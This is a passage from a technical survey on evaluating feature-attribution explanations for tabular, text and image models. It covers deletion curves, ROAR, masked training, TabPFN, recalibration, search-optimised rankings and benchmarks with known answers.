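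Removing the same columns from every row prevents this leak, but the test then evaluates a global ranking and provides little information about any single applicant. In either form, as *GANMEX* (2020) puts it, ROAR is more an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. That may be useful to someone choosing which columns to stop collecting.

### ROAR on house prices and particle collisions

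Hama and colleagues ran ROAR on both their tables, the Bangalore houses and the CERN collisions. They tested only Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients because of the computation required. They removed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 100% of the features, replacing continuous values with the training mean and discrete ones with the mode, and retrained the network at each level. The score was the prediction error on held-out rows, averaged over five runs.

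Unexpectedly, the error rose in nearly a straight line from its value with all the features to its value with none, so removing the features ranked most important reduced accuracy about as much as removing those ranked least important. Both methods had clearly beaten random orders on both tables in the ordinary insertion and deletion tests.

They suggest two possible reasons. Perhaps neither method can identify the features that matter for this task, or perhaps most features can be replaced by some combination of the others. The second reason is easy to believe for the CERN data, since half of the 16 features can be calculated from the rest. Perfect redundancy would normally produce a curve that changes little until the last copy of the information is removed, then jumps. But each row loses its own set of features, so the jumps could come at different deletion levels and average out to roughly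 a line.

The first reason is compatible with the good results on the ordinary tests. Those tests measure how much a feature changes the prediction, and a feature can change predictions a lot without making them more accurate.

Hama and colleagues also compared ranking features by the absolute size of their attributions with ranking them by signed value. Absolute size should work better, because prediction error doesn't depend on whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction, and the signed ranking leaves the strongest negative features until last. They included the signed ranking as a control that should have done worse, but it did nearly as well. On the house prices, integrated gradients sorted by absolute value did better than Kernel SHAP, the reverse of their order on the insertion test.

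A straight line is also an imperfect baseline here, because the curve for a random order can bend away from it when features interact or duplicate each other. Without a random control, the curves can't show how much better than chance the rankings were. They do show that which features were removed first had little effect on a retrained network's performance, and that a method's success on an ordinary deletion test doesn't carry over to ROAR.

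### Training with randomly hidden features

A modeller can avoid retraining at every step by training one model that handles any set of missing features. For each training row, the computer picks a random set $S$ of features to keep, hides the rest behind a marker and asks the model to predict the outcome anyway. With squared error, training looks for the model $g$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Bigl[\bigl(Y - g(X_S, S)\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

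The model receives $S$ as well as the kept values, so it can tell a hidden zero from a real one.

For any given $S$ and $x_S$, the best output under squared error is the average outcome among the rows that look like this to the model. If chance alone decided what to hide, these are typical of all rows with the kept values $x_S$, so the best output is $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S = x_S]$. With nothing hidden, the same model returns $f(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$. Averaging these full predictions over everyone who shares the kept values gives

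$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid X_S = x_S\bigr] = g(x_S, S).$$

So the model's output for a partial row is the conditional average of its own outputs for full rows. Conditional sampling estimates the same quantity, but here it takes one model run and no draws. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, gives the same result for class probabilities.

The argument fails if the hiding depends on the data. In the earlier example, 15 of the 25 low-income applicants have a high debt ratio and a 0.9 probability of default, and the other 10 have a low ratio and a 0.1 probability. If the ratio is hidden at random, the model learns to predict 0.58 when it is missing. If the ratio is instead hidden for 80% of the high-ratio applicants and 20% of the others, the rows with a hidden ratio contain 12 high-ratio applicants and two low-ratio ones, and the model learns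 to predict 0.79. The prediction is higher because a missing ratio is now associated with high debt. The missing-value branches of a tree model pick up the same kind of association when blanks in the training data aren't random.

The choice of which inputs to hide needs to be independent of the data only during training. During the test, the ranking determines that choice, but the model has already learned to treat it as uninformative. ROAR's models can learn from information leaked by the choice because they are trained on rows that the ranking has altered.

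How often each pattern appears in training also matters. If the computer hides each of 20 features with probability one half, only about one row in 52,000 has exactly one feature hidden, so training includes almost no examples of the first step of the deletion curve. If it instead draws a hiding rate uniformly between 0% and 100% for each row and hides features at that rate, every number of hidden features from 0 to 20 is equally common, so one row in 21 has exactly one hidden.

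### Precedents from text models

Researchers have tested this kind of training mainly on language models that classify text. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) call it counterfactual training in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They added a second copy of every training text, with the same label but with a random 50% to 95% of its words removed. Across six datasets, accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 percentage points on average, while accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points.

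They do this because a model that never saw the mask marker in training responds to it in a way that reflects random starting weights and design choices instead of anything learned from data. People who read an explanation don't expect it to depend on starting weights or design choices. This differs from the usual objection to unfamiliar inputs, since they accept that for a single trained model there is no doubt about why the output changed. The tester replaced some features and nothing else.

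Scores changed a great deal after counterfactual training. One metric, a deletion test at a few fixed levels, measures how much confidence the model loses when the supposedly important words are removed. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, this score fell from 55.8 to 31.6 points for explanations found by random search. The order of methods could change too. Another metric measures the loss of confidence when only the important words are kept, so a lower score is better. On a dataset of sentence pairs, a method called Anchors did better than LIME on ordinary models (11.9 against 20.0) but worse on models with counterfactual training (31.0 against 27.1).

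Madsen and colleagues left half of every training batch complete to protect ordinary accuracy, and masked each text in the other half at a random rate between 0% and 100%. They applied this to 16 datasets and also checked whether the masked test texts were familiar to the model. They recorded the usual range of the network's internal activations on randomly masked validation texts, then looked for test texts whose activations fell outside it. This check can reveal unfamiliar inputs but can't prove that there are none.

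Their test also recomputes the attributions after each removal, because a word can become important once its near-synonym is gone. Recomputing works well for evaluating an attribution method, but it is less suitable for checking an explanation already given to a loan applicant, who received only one ranking.

Most of the recipe also works for tables. Each feature can have an extra yes-or-no column that marks whether its value is hidden, and a tabular network is usually small enough to train on many masked copies. The check on activations requires a neural network, though, so users of boosted trees would need a different check. Madsen and colleagues also attribute their success partly to the spare capacity of large language models. A small network fitted to 1,000 loan records has to learn to predict with every combination of columns from those same records, and it may lose more than 0.7 points.

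If the model the bank uses for decisions was trained with hidden features, the curve tests that model. If the bank trains a second model just for the test, the curve describes the second model instead. Hase and colleagues make this criticism of EVAL-X, an earlier proposal that trains a separate model to judge explanations.

Even for a deployed model that accepts missing inputs, the curve measures how much the output changes when features are hidden, whereas an applicant might ask which features the model used for the actual prediction. For example, a model could return $x_1$ when given complete rows, ignoring its near-duplicate $x_2$, but return $0.9\,x_2$ when $x_1$ is hidden. Deleting $x_1$ then barely changes the output, although the model relied on $x_1$ for the actual prediction.

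### Dropping columns from TabPFN

TabPFN seems to give the effect of retraining with little extra computation, because it uses the training rows as context and needs no separate training for a new table. To remove a feature, a tester can leave its column out of both the context and the row being explained. Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN*, used this method to compute Shapley values without the approximations that retraining normally requires.

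The software library shapiq builds this idea into its TabPFN explainer, calling it remove-and-recontextualize. For each set of kept features, the explainer deletes the other columns from the training rows and from the row being explained, gives TabPFN the narrower table and records the new prediction. This creates no hybrid rows, and no row reveals which features were important, because every row loses the same columns. In the example in shapiq's *Explaining TabPFN*, the context is 30 California housing records with eight features, and the prediction for one house is 0.859. The program can't compute a prediction from a table with no columns, so the example uses the average prediction, 2.086, in that case.

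The method is faithful to the model, as its documentation says, if "the model" means the pretrained network, whose weights stay the same and which accepts tables of different widths. But the predictor that produced 0.859 was that network together with eight columns of context. When a column is removed, the network infers again how the remaining seven relate to price. Without latitude, for example, it can rely more on longitude or income. The method is therefore a low-compute form of ROAR for a single row, and it hides reliance on related columns in the same way.

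To explain the original predictor, a tester can replace the true house prices in the context rows with that predictor's outputs. TabPFN then estimates what the predictor would return on average given the kept columns. Olsen and Christensen used TabPFN this way to explain other models, with a separate regression for each set of kept columns. TabPFN also accepts blanks in a row, which would leave the original context intact. But a model that accepts missing inputs doesn't necessarily predict well with them, and Olsen and Christensen got poor results when the context rows were complete and blanks appeared only at prediction time.

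### Deleting fields from a prompt

Language models can also classify tabular data if each row is written out as text. A prompt can vary in length, so a tester can remove a feature by deleting its text. Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026), in *TabSHAP*, did this with an eight-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on rows written in the form "age:50 workclass:private". They deleted both the name and the value of a field, because deleting only part of it could turn an age of 50 into an age of 0.

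The TabSHAP paper tested its own ranking on two public datasets, Adult Income (48,842 people, 14 features) and Heart Disease (1,025 patients, 13 features). The test deleted up to ten fields from each row and tracked the probability of the class the model had originally predicted. It compared deletion in TabSHAP order with deletion in random order and in the order given by SHAP values from a separate XGBoost model. TabSHAP order produced the sharpest drops on both datasets. The paper shows the curves only as plots, without the areas under them or error estimates, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

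Neither rival ranking is very hard to beat. The XGBoost ranking explains a different model, and the two models' global rankings on the income data had a correlation of only about 0.65. TabSHAP also has an advantage in this test because it computes its attributions by deleting the same fields from the same prompts. A stronger test would compare TabSHAP with other methods for explaining the language model itself.

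The test runs on the original model, with the same weights and no invented values, but the shortened prompts may be unfamiliar to that model. A prompt with four fields is still valid because the instructions around the fields stay the same, but the fine-tuning rows had 13 or 14 fields. Chaudhary and colleagues don't report any check of how the model responds to shorter prompts. Hase and colleagues tested similar deletions on ordinary text classifiers by removing random words and closing the gaps. In one comparison, accuracy fell 4.7 points further than when the model received the full text with instructions to ignore the words. After counterfactual training, the choice of removal method made almost no difference. The equivalent for a tabular language model would be to drop random fields during fine-tuning.

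A simpler warning sign, which requires no training, is a drop in the combined probability of the words that stand for the classes. TabSHAP adds up these probabilities for each class and rescales the totals to sum to 1. Suppose the model gives "yes" 0.90 and "no" 0.05 on the full prompt, but 0.02 and 0.01 on a prompt with three fields. The combined probability falls from 0.95 to 0.03, so the model has nearly stopped answering the question. After rescaling, the probability of "yes" falls only from 0.95 to 0.67, which looks like an ordinary loss of evidence. Plotting the combined probability before rescaling would reveal the problem.

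### Recalibrating the outputs

In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) adjust a model's outputs without changing the model. They correct for missingness bias, the tendency of a model's predictions to shift towards one class when features are removed. In their main example, a classifier of brain scans starts to predict "healthy" when parts of the image are blacked out, even if the tumour is still visible.

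They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on altered and on complete inputs. If these shares are $q_c$ and $p_c$ for class $c$, the score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$\sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c},$$

which is zero when the shares are equal. Suppose a bank's model approves 70% of complete applications, but 95% after half of the features have been replaced with their means. The bias is then $0.95\ln(0.95/0.70) + 0.05\ln(0.05/0.30) = 0.20$.

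However, a score of zero isn't always the right target. With every feature hidden, a sound model would give each applicant the same average probability and so approve all of them, which scores $\ln(1/0.70) = 0.36$. This counts as bias under the measure, although it is the correct response to having no information. A model that wrongly rejected as many applicants as it wrongly approved would also score zero, despite its errors.

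The correction, called MCal, replaces the model's raw class scores $z$ for an altered input with $Wz + b$. It fits the matrix $W$ and vector $b$ by minimising the cross-entropy between the corrected prediction and the class the model gave the complete input. Any local minimum of this loss is also a global one. Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each fraction of features removed. With two classes, each correction has six parameters and takes seconds to fit.

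Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on XGBoost models for three medical tables, using mean replacement. The uncorrected bias was 0.102 on one table. Retraining on altered rows gave a bias of about 0.006 on all three, while MCal reduced the bias to 0.00002 on one. XGBoost's built-in handling of missing values increased the bias on two of the tables. The comparison with retraining somewhat favours MCal, because each correction was fitted to one removal rate, whereas the retrained model was used for all of them. They report that a single correction for all rates usually did worse than retraining.

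These results concern the balance of predicted classes. The only evidence that attributions improve comes from the brain scans, where LIME and SHAP explanations of the corrected model scored better at identifying the features needed for a prediction.

If a two-class model outputs a single log-odds score $s$, the correction replaces it with $\alpha s + \beta$, using the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for every row at a given removal rate. This can undo a general drift towards approval. But the correction depends only on $s$, so it can't distinguish a sensible hybrid row from an impossible one with the same score, and if the original model's score for a row is arbitrary, the corrected score is too. As long as $\alpha$ is positive, the correction also never changes which of two rankings has the lower output on a deletion curve after the same number of removals.

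## Does a better score mean a more faithful explanation?

One attribution method can get a better deletion score than another because it is more faithful, because its calculation resembles the test, or because someone built it to maximise the score. All three reasons remain possible even when both methods are tested on the same model, with the same rows and replacement values, and the gap is too large to be chance. Researchers usually conclude from such a gap that the better-scoring method is more faithful.

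### When the explainer and the test share reference values

Suppose a linear model adds two features, and an applicant's values are 3 and 2. Relative to an average applicant, whose values are both 0, the first feature contributes 3 and the second 2. Relative to another applicant, whose values are 2.5 and 0, they contribute 0.5 and 2. Both sets of attributions are exact, but they rank the features in opposite orders. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

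| Explainer baseline | Deleted first | Area with (0, 0) as replacement | Area with (2.5, 0) as replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | First feature | 2.25 | 4.125 |
| (2.5, 0) | Second feature | 2.75 | 3.375 |

Each ranking wins when the test takes its replacement values from that ranking's own reference row. The choice of replacement values therefore partly determines the winner, which is why Hameed and colleagues varied the explainer baseline and the replacement rule separately.

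Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, describe the same problem for a whole family of tests, which use the attributions to predict the model's outputs on altered rows near the explained one. If $I$ is the vector of attributions and $z$ an altered row, the predicted output is $f(x) + I\cdot(z-x)$. With $\ell$ as the measure of error, the winning attributions are by definition

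$$I^*(x) = \arg\min_I \sum_{z} \ell\bigl(f(z),\; f(x) + I\cdot(z-x)\bigr).$$

With squared error, the choice of altered rows determines which method scores best. LIME scores best when the rows are made by adding normally distributed noise to the explained row, and the gradient scores best when the variance of that noise is close to zero. SHAP scores best on a weighted sample of rows that mix the explained row with the average row. A deletion curve uses only the order of the attributions, so it doesn't fit this formula exactly, but the linear example has the same bias.

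A matched test can still be fair. If a rejected applicant wants to know why her score differs from the average applicant's, the average row is the right baseline for the attributions and the right replacement in the test. An explainer that uses another baseline then scores poorly because it explains a different comparison.

A method that uses the same row as the test doesn't always score well either. In the CERN tests with the average row, LIME did far worse than Kernel SHAP on deletion, although both used that row. A matched test can therefore show real differences in how well methods handle one comparison, but it doesn't show that the comparison was a good choice.

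### Training an explainer on the insertion area

Møller and colleagues went further than matching the test and trained an explainer on the insertion area itself. Their method, Ra-NEM, works on image classifiers. A second neural network reads the classifier's internal activations for an image and gives each pixel a score, while the classifier stays fixed. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a random number $k$ between 1 and the number of pixels, $d$.
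2. Keep the $k$ pixels with the highest scores and replace the rest.
3. Run the classifier on the altered image and record the probability of the class it originally predicted.
4. Adjust the explainer to raise this probability.

Every $k$ is equally likely, so the average recorded probability is the insertion area. Training therefore maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Bigl[\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} f_c\bigl(x \text{ with only its top } k \text{ pixels kept}\bigr)\Bigr],$$

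where $f_c$ is that probability. A tiny change in a pixel's score usually leaves the top $k$ pixels the same, which would give the training algorithm no gradient to follow. Ra-NEM avoids this by adding random noise to the scores before sorting them and by using a smooth approximation of the cut-off when it computes the gradient.

The test score was the insertion area minus the deletion area, on 1,000 photographs and four classifiers. Ra-NEM averaged 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE, the method that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced with their deletion test, and 0.374 for integrated gradients. The closest rival averaged 0.455, but over only three of the classifiers. Ra-NEM did worst on the classifier VGG16, where it came fifth, 0.139 behind RISE.

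Møller and colleagues trained Ra-NEM with blurring, zeros and random noise as replacements. They used blurring and zeros in the test, and on one classifier they compared all three. Ra-NEM beat RISE and integrated gradients with each replacement in that comparison, but it had seen them all in training, so the result can't show how it would do with an unfamiliar one.

They also treat maximising the insertion area as equivalent to optimising the deletion area. That holds for their deletion formula, which removes the lowest-ranked features first, keeping the $d-i$ highest-ranked after $i$ deletions. Their deletion curve therefore passes through the same rows as the insertion curve, in reverse order. The usual deletion curve removes the highest-ranked features first and passes through different rows.

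The difference matters when features overlap. Suppose a table records income twice, monthly and annually. Restoring either income column to a fully replaced row raises the model's output by 0.60, and restoring the other as well adds nothing. Restoring the missed-payments column adds 0.40.

| Ranking | Insertion area (higher is better) | Usual deletion area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income, missed payments, annual income | 0.700 | 0.700 |
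| Missed payments, monthly income, annual income | 0.633 | 0.567 |
| Monthly income, annual income, missed payments | 0.567 | 0.633 |

The ranking with the best insertion area has the worst deletion area, because annual income keeps the output at 1.00 after monthly income is deleted. An explainer perfectly trained to optimize insertion area would choose this ranking.

Ra-NEM did well on a test that resembles deletion. Following its rankings, the predicted class changed after 17% of the image had been replaced on one classifier and 21% on another, compared with 24% and 44% for RISE. This result applies to the photographs and classifiers tested, and doesn't follow from the training objective.

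### Searching for the best order

If a good explanation is one that scores high, a program can search directly for the best-scoring ranking. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, asked why anyone should then use LIME or SHAP. They ran a beam search, keeping 100 partial rankings at a time, on a classifier that labels sentences as positive or negative. The search maximized the difference between two standard scores for text, which equals the insertion area minus the deletion area.

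They then checked the searched rankings on texts where they knew which words mattered. They gave the texts random labels and planted words that revealed the label, so a classifier could succeed only by using those words. In one version they added a short sentence of praise or complaint, and in another they changed common words and punctuation, for example turning "a" into "the". Precision is the share of the relevant words that an explanation ranks at the top.

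| Method | Insertion minus deletion | Precision, added sentences | Precision, changed words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.720 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.649 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| SHAP | 0.578 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.481 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Occlusion | 0.469 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Plain gradient | 0.218 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Random | 0.006 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

Occlusion removes one word at a time and uses the change in output as that word's attribution. Random rankings do far worse in every column, so the score separates real explanations from random ones, but it is a poor guide to how the real ones rank against each other. The plain gradient has by far the lowest score of the established methods, yet it finds the added sentences more reliably than SHAP, integrated gradients or the search. The scores and the precisions come from different trained classifiers, so the table compares methods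 in general, not individual explanations.

The search did best, with a precision of 0.92, when only one class had added sentences. In that case, deleting the added sentence turns the text into an ordinary example of the other class, so the deletion test matches the way the texts were made. When both classes have added sentences, deletion no longer produces an ordinary example of the other class, and the search loses its advantage.

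Zhou and Shah recommend the search to practitioners, and it also did reasonably well on most of the other metrics they tried. But they point out that anyone can make any explainer win by choosing a metric that scores explanations on their closeness to that explainer's output. A win is therefore evidence for an explainer only to the extent that there are independent reasons to trust the metric. They would prefer to measure practical benefits, such as whether explanations help people find spurious correlations or audit a model for fairness.

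Wang and Wang (2024), in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, ran a similar search on photographs divided into 49 patches. They used simulated annealing, which repeatedly swaps two patches in the order and sometimes accepts a worse order to avoid getting stuck. Their score was again equivalent to insertion minus deletion, summed over the patches. On one classifier, the search reached 31.7 to 33.8, depending on the replacement values, while the best of eight attribution methods reached 16.2 to 17.4. So the method that wins an ordinary comparison can still score far below the best attainable score.

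Wang and Wang also criticise how researchers validate deletion tests. Many studies favour a version of the test because it ranks a few popular explainers consistently, even though the test is meant to show whether those explainers are any good. The conclusion can depend on which explainers a study includes. In their example, changing the replacement values greatly altered the scores of integrated gradients but had much less effect on those of Grad-CAM, which produces smoother maps.

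The best deletion order became noisier when the patches were smaller. Wang and Wang attribute this to unfamiliar inputs, because a search for the order that lowers the model's output fastest can select patches whose removal distorts the image, even if those patches contain nothing relevant.

The same can happen in a table. The earlier thermometer model has an extra term that applies only when the second reading is higher. A search for the smallest deletion area would rank that reading first solely because of the model's outputs on impossible rows.

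If the score is the only evidence for this ranking, it supports only the claim that no other order has a smaller area under this replacement rule. That is a fact about the function, and it doesn't explain any prediction the model makes for a real row. A ranking found by search sometimes has a meaning apart from its score. For example, with a single reference row and no interactions among more than two features, maximising insertion minus deletion gives the Shapley order, as the earlier formula for the total ABC implies.

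### Benchmarks with known answers

To test whether a score tracks faithfulness, researchers need cases where they know the correct explanation by other means. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) built XAI-Bench, a collection of artificial tables, for this purpose in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*. Because they chose each table's distribution, they can compute the conditional averages that other researchers have to estimate, and use them to calculate the conditional Shapley values. Sithakoul et al. (2024), in *BEExAI*, list six attribution methods and five scores in XAI-Bench, including ROAR and a comparison with the true Shapley values. They caution that synthetic data may not represent real cases accurately.

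Judging explanations by their agreement with conditional Shapley values also assumes that removed features should be sampled conditionally on the ones that remain, which is disputed. Conditional Shapley values can credit a feature the model doesn't read if it is correlated with one the model does read, so an explanation that credits only the features the model reads can count as wrong.

OpenXAI, a benchmark that Agarwal and colleagues published in 2022, takes a linear model's coefficients as the correct explanation for every row, as Rawal and colleagues explain. Suppose a logistic regression has coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3, and an applicant is 0.1 above average on the first feature and 2 above average on the second. Replacing the two values with their averages lowers the log-odds by 0.07 and 0.60 respectively. A deletion curve with mean replacement therefore favours ranking the second feature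 first for this applicant, even though the coefficients rank the first feature higher for every applicant.

The plain gradient of a logistic regression always ranks features in the order of the coefficients, so it gets a perfect rank correlation when the coefficients are the standard. In the deletion tests on Bangalore house prices, the plain gradient did worse than random orders. Neither result alone shows whether the gradient is faithful, because the coefficients describe sensitivity to small changes, while the deletion test measures the effect of a particular replacement.

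According to *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024), other tabular studies have compared attributions with analytical gradients, Shapley values, or the effects of the separate terms in an additive rule.

### A known rule is not a known model

Researchers who generate a table know the rule behind the outcomes, but they usually test explanations of a model fitted to that table, and the model may use different features from the rule. For example, the lasso that Chen and colleagues fitted to simulated drug responses could drop genes that the response depended on. A faithful explanation would give those genes no importance, which would count as an error if the explanation were compared with the rule.

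The opposite error can occur when a model responds to a feature that the rule ignores, as one of Hooker and Mentch's random forests did. High accuracy doesn't remove the problem, because models can use correlated columns differently and still make nearly the same predictions.

*EXACT* (2024), which describes a benchmarking platform, argues that explanations should be judged by the data. It reasons that nobody can understand a model with several inputs without knowing the distribution of its training data, so researchers should first make sure that explanations are correct by data-based standards. Explanations that meet these standards are true to the data, but a bank that has to explain its own model needs explanations that are true to the model.

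*XAI-Units* (2025) pairs each synthetic dataset with a hand-built neural network that has perfect accuracy and a specific behaviour to explain, so the model itself is known. Someone must still decide what counts as the correct attribution. Sarpong and Commey consider that question usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which formal requirements one prefers.

### Models built to hide a feature

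Rawal and colleagues tested evaluation scores on models built to mislead LIME or SHAP, reproducing an attack by Slack and colleagues on credit, reoffending and crime data. On real rows, the models use only a protected feature, such as race or sex, but LIME or SHAP names harmless "foil" features instead. A valid score should therefore be better for explanations that put the protected feature first.

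They compared three scores. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) adds normally distributed noise to the top-ranked feature and measures the average change in output, much like the first step of a deletion curve. PGU disturbs features ranked as unimportant, and a small change is better. Their own method, AXE, uses only unaltered rows. It finds the rows closest to the explained row on the top-ranked features alone, then checks whether the model's predictions for those neighbours match its prediction for the explained row.

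AXE rated the correct explanations better in all ten cases, while PGI failed to do so in three and PGU in seven. On a German credit model designed to fool LIME, PGI scored the protected feature at 0.032 and the foil at 0.148, while AXE scored them at 1.000 and 0.680.

PGI did worse than its three failures suggest. On one of the COMPAS models, it passed because the protected feature scored 0.006 and the foil scored 0, but other features scored 0.067. The protected feature scored higher than every alternative in only four of the ten cases, all on the crime data.

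Rawal and colleagues attribute the failures to the similarity between these scores and the explainers the models were built to fool. Similarity can't be the whole reason, because PGI's noise resembles LIME's, yet PGI failed on fewer of the models built to fool LIME (one of five) than of those built to fool SHAP (two of five).

AXE has a different weakness. It measures how well a feature predicts the model's output, not whether the model uses it. If two columns are identical, they have the same nearest neighbours and get the same score, even if the model ignores one of them. AXE also can't distinguish two models that make the same predictions on every row, because it never runs them on any other inputs.

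This limits a later claim in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) that AXE can determine when a model uses protected attributes. AXE can do so if the protected attribute predicts the output better than the other columns do, but not if another column always matches that attribute.

A tester who uses AXE should also exclude the explained row from its own neighbours, which the published algorithm does not do. Otherwise, with one neighbour and a continuous feature, the row would match itself and almost every explanation would get a perfect score.

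### Scores that disagree

When there is no known answer to check against, different scores may not agree on which explanations are faithful. Rawal and colleagues compared nine scores on four tabular datasets, with seven explainers and two types of model. The six scores that measure agreement with the coefficients differed significantly. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr and colleagues, 2023) had already examined this kind of disagreement. PGI and PGU ranked random explanations surprisingly high.

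Some of this disagreement is legitimate because the scores test different properties. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* rewrites eight published criteria in a common form. Some require the attributions to predict or track changes in the output, while others require only that disturbing the top-ranked features changes the output. Infidelity belongs to the first group and, as DFKI describes it, uses the mean squared error between predicted and actual changes. Doubling every attribution can make this score much worse but does not change a deletion curve.

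Pereira and colleagues give an example from their 32 tabular datasets. The table shows averages for models with F1 scores of 85% to 90%, on rows that all the models classified correctly.

| Score | Feature ablation | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match between attributions and changes in output (higher is better) | 0.907 | −0.082 | 0.374 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.542 | 0.548 | 0.563 |
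| Change in the explanation after small changes to the row (lower is better) | 0.135 | 0.242 | 1.251 |

Kernel SHAP scores well ahead of LIME on the first score and slightly behind it on the second. The third score measures stability, and an explanation can be stable without being faithful. Feature ablation's lead on the first score is similar to a result Zhou and Shah prove for occlusion, which applies the same idea to words. If a test compares attributions with the effect of removing each feature alone, a method that computes those effects must get the highest possible rank correlation.

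A metric can even favour random rankings. One metric that Zhou and Shah tried restores words from least to most important and checks whether the output rises steadily. Random rankings scored 0.599, better than every real method. This may be because a good ranking leaves most of the rise until the last few words, whereas a random one spreads it out.

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposes judging metrics by their diagnosticity, the probability that a metric gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports that the two scores Zhou and Shah combined had higher diagnosticity than other metrics for text, but that unfamiliar inputs are a problem for both. To estimate diagnosticity, researchers need pairs in which they already know which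 explanation is more faithful. They can easily pair a real explanation with a random one, but a metric that ranks all such pairs correctly can still rank two real methods in the wrong order, as happened in the experiments with planted words.

Agreement between metrics is also weaker evidence if they use the same replacement values. When zeros produce rows unlike the training data, a deletion curve, an insertion curve and a correlation score that all use zeros can favour the same ranking because of how the model behaves on those rows, whether or not the ranking is faithful.
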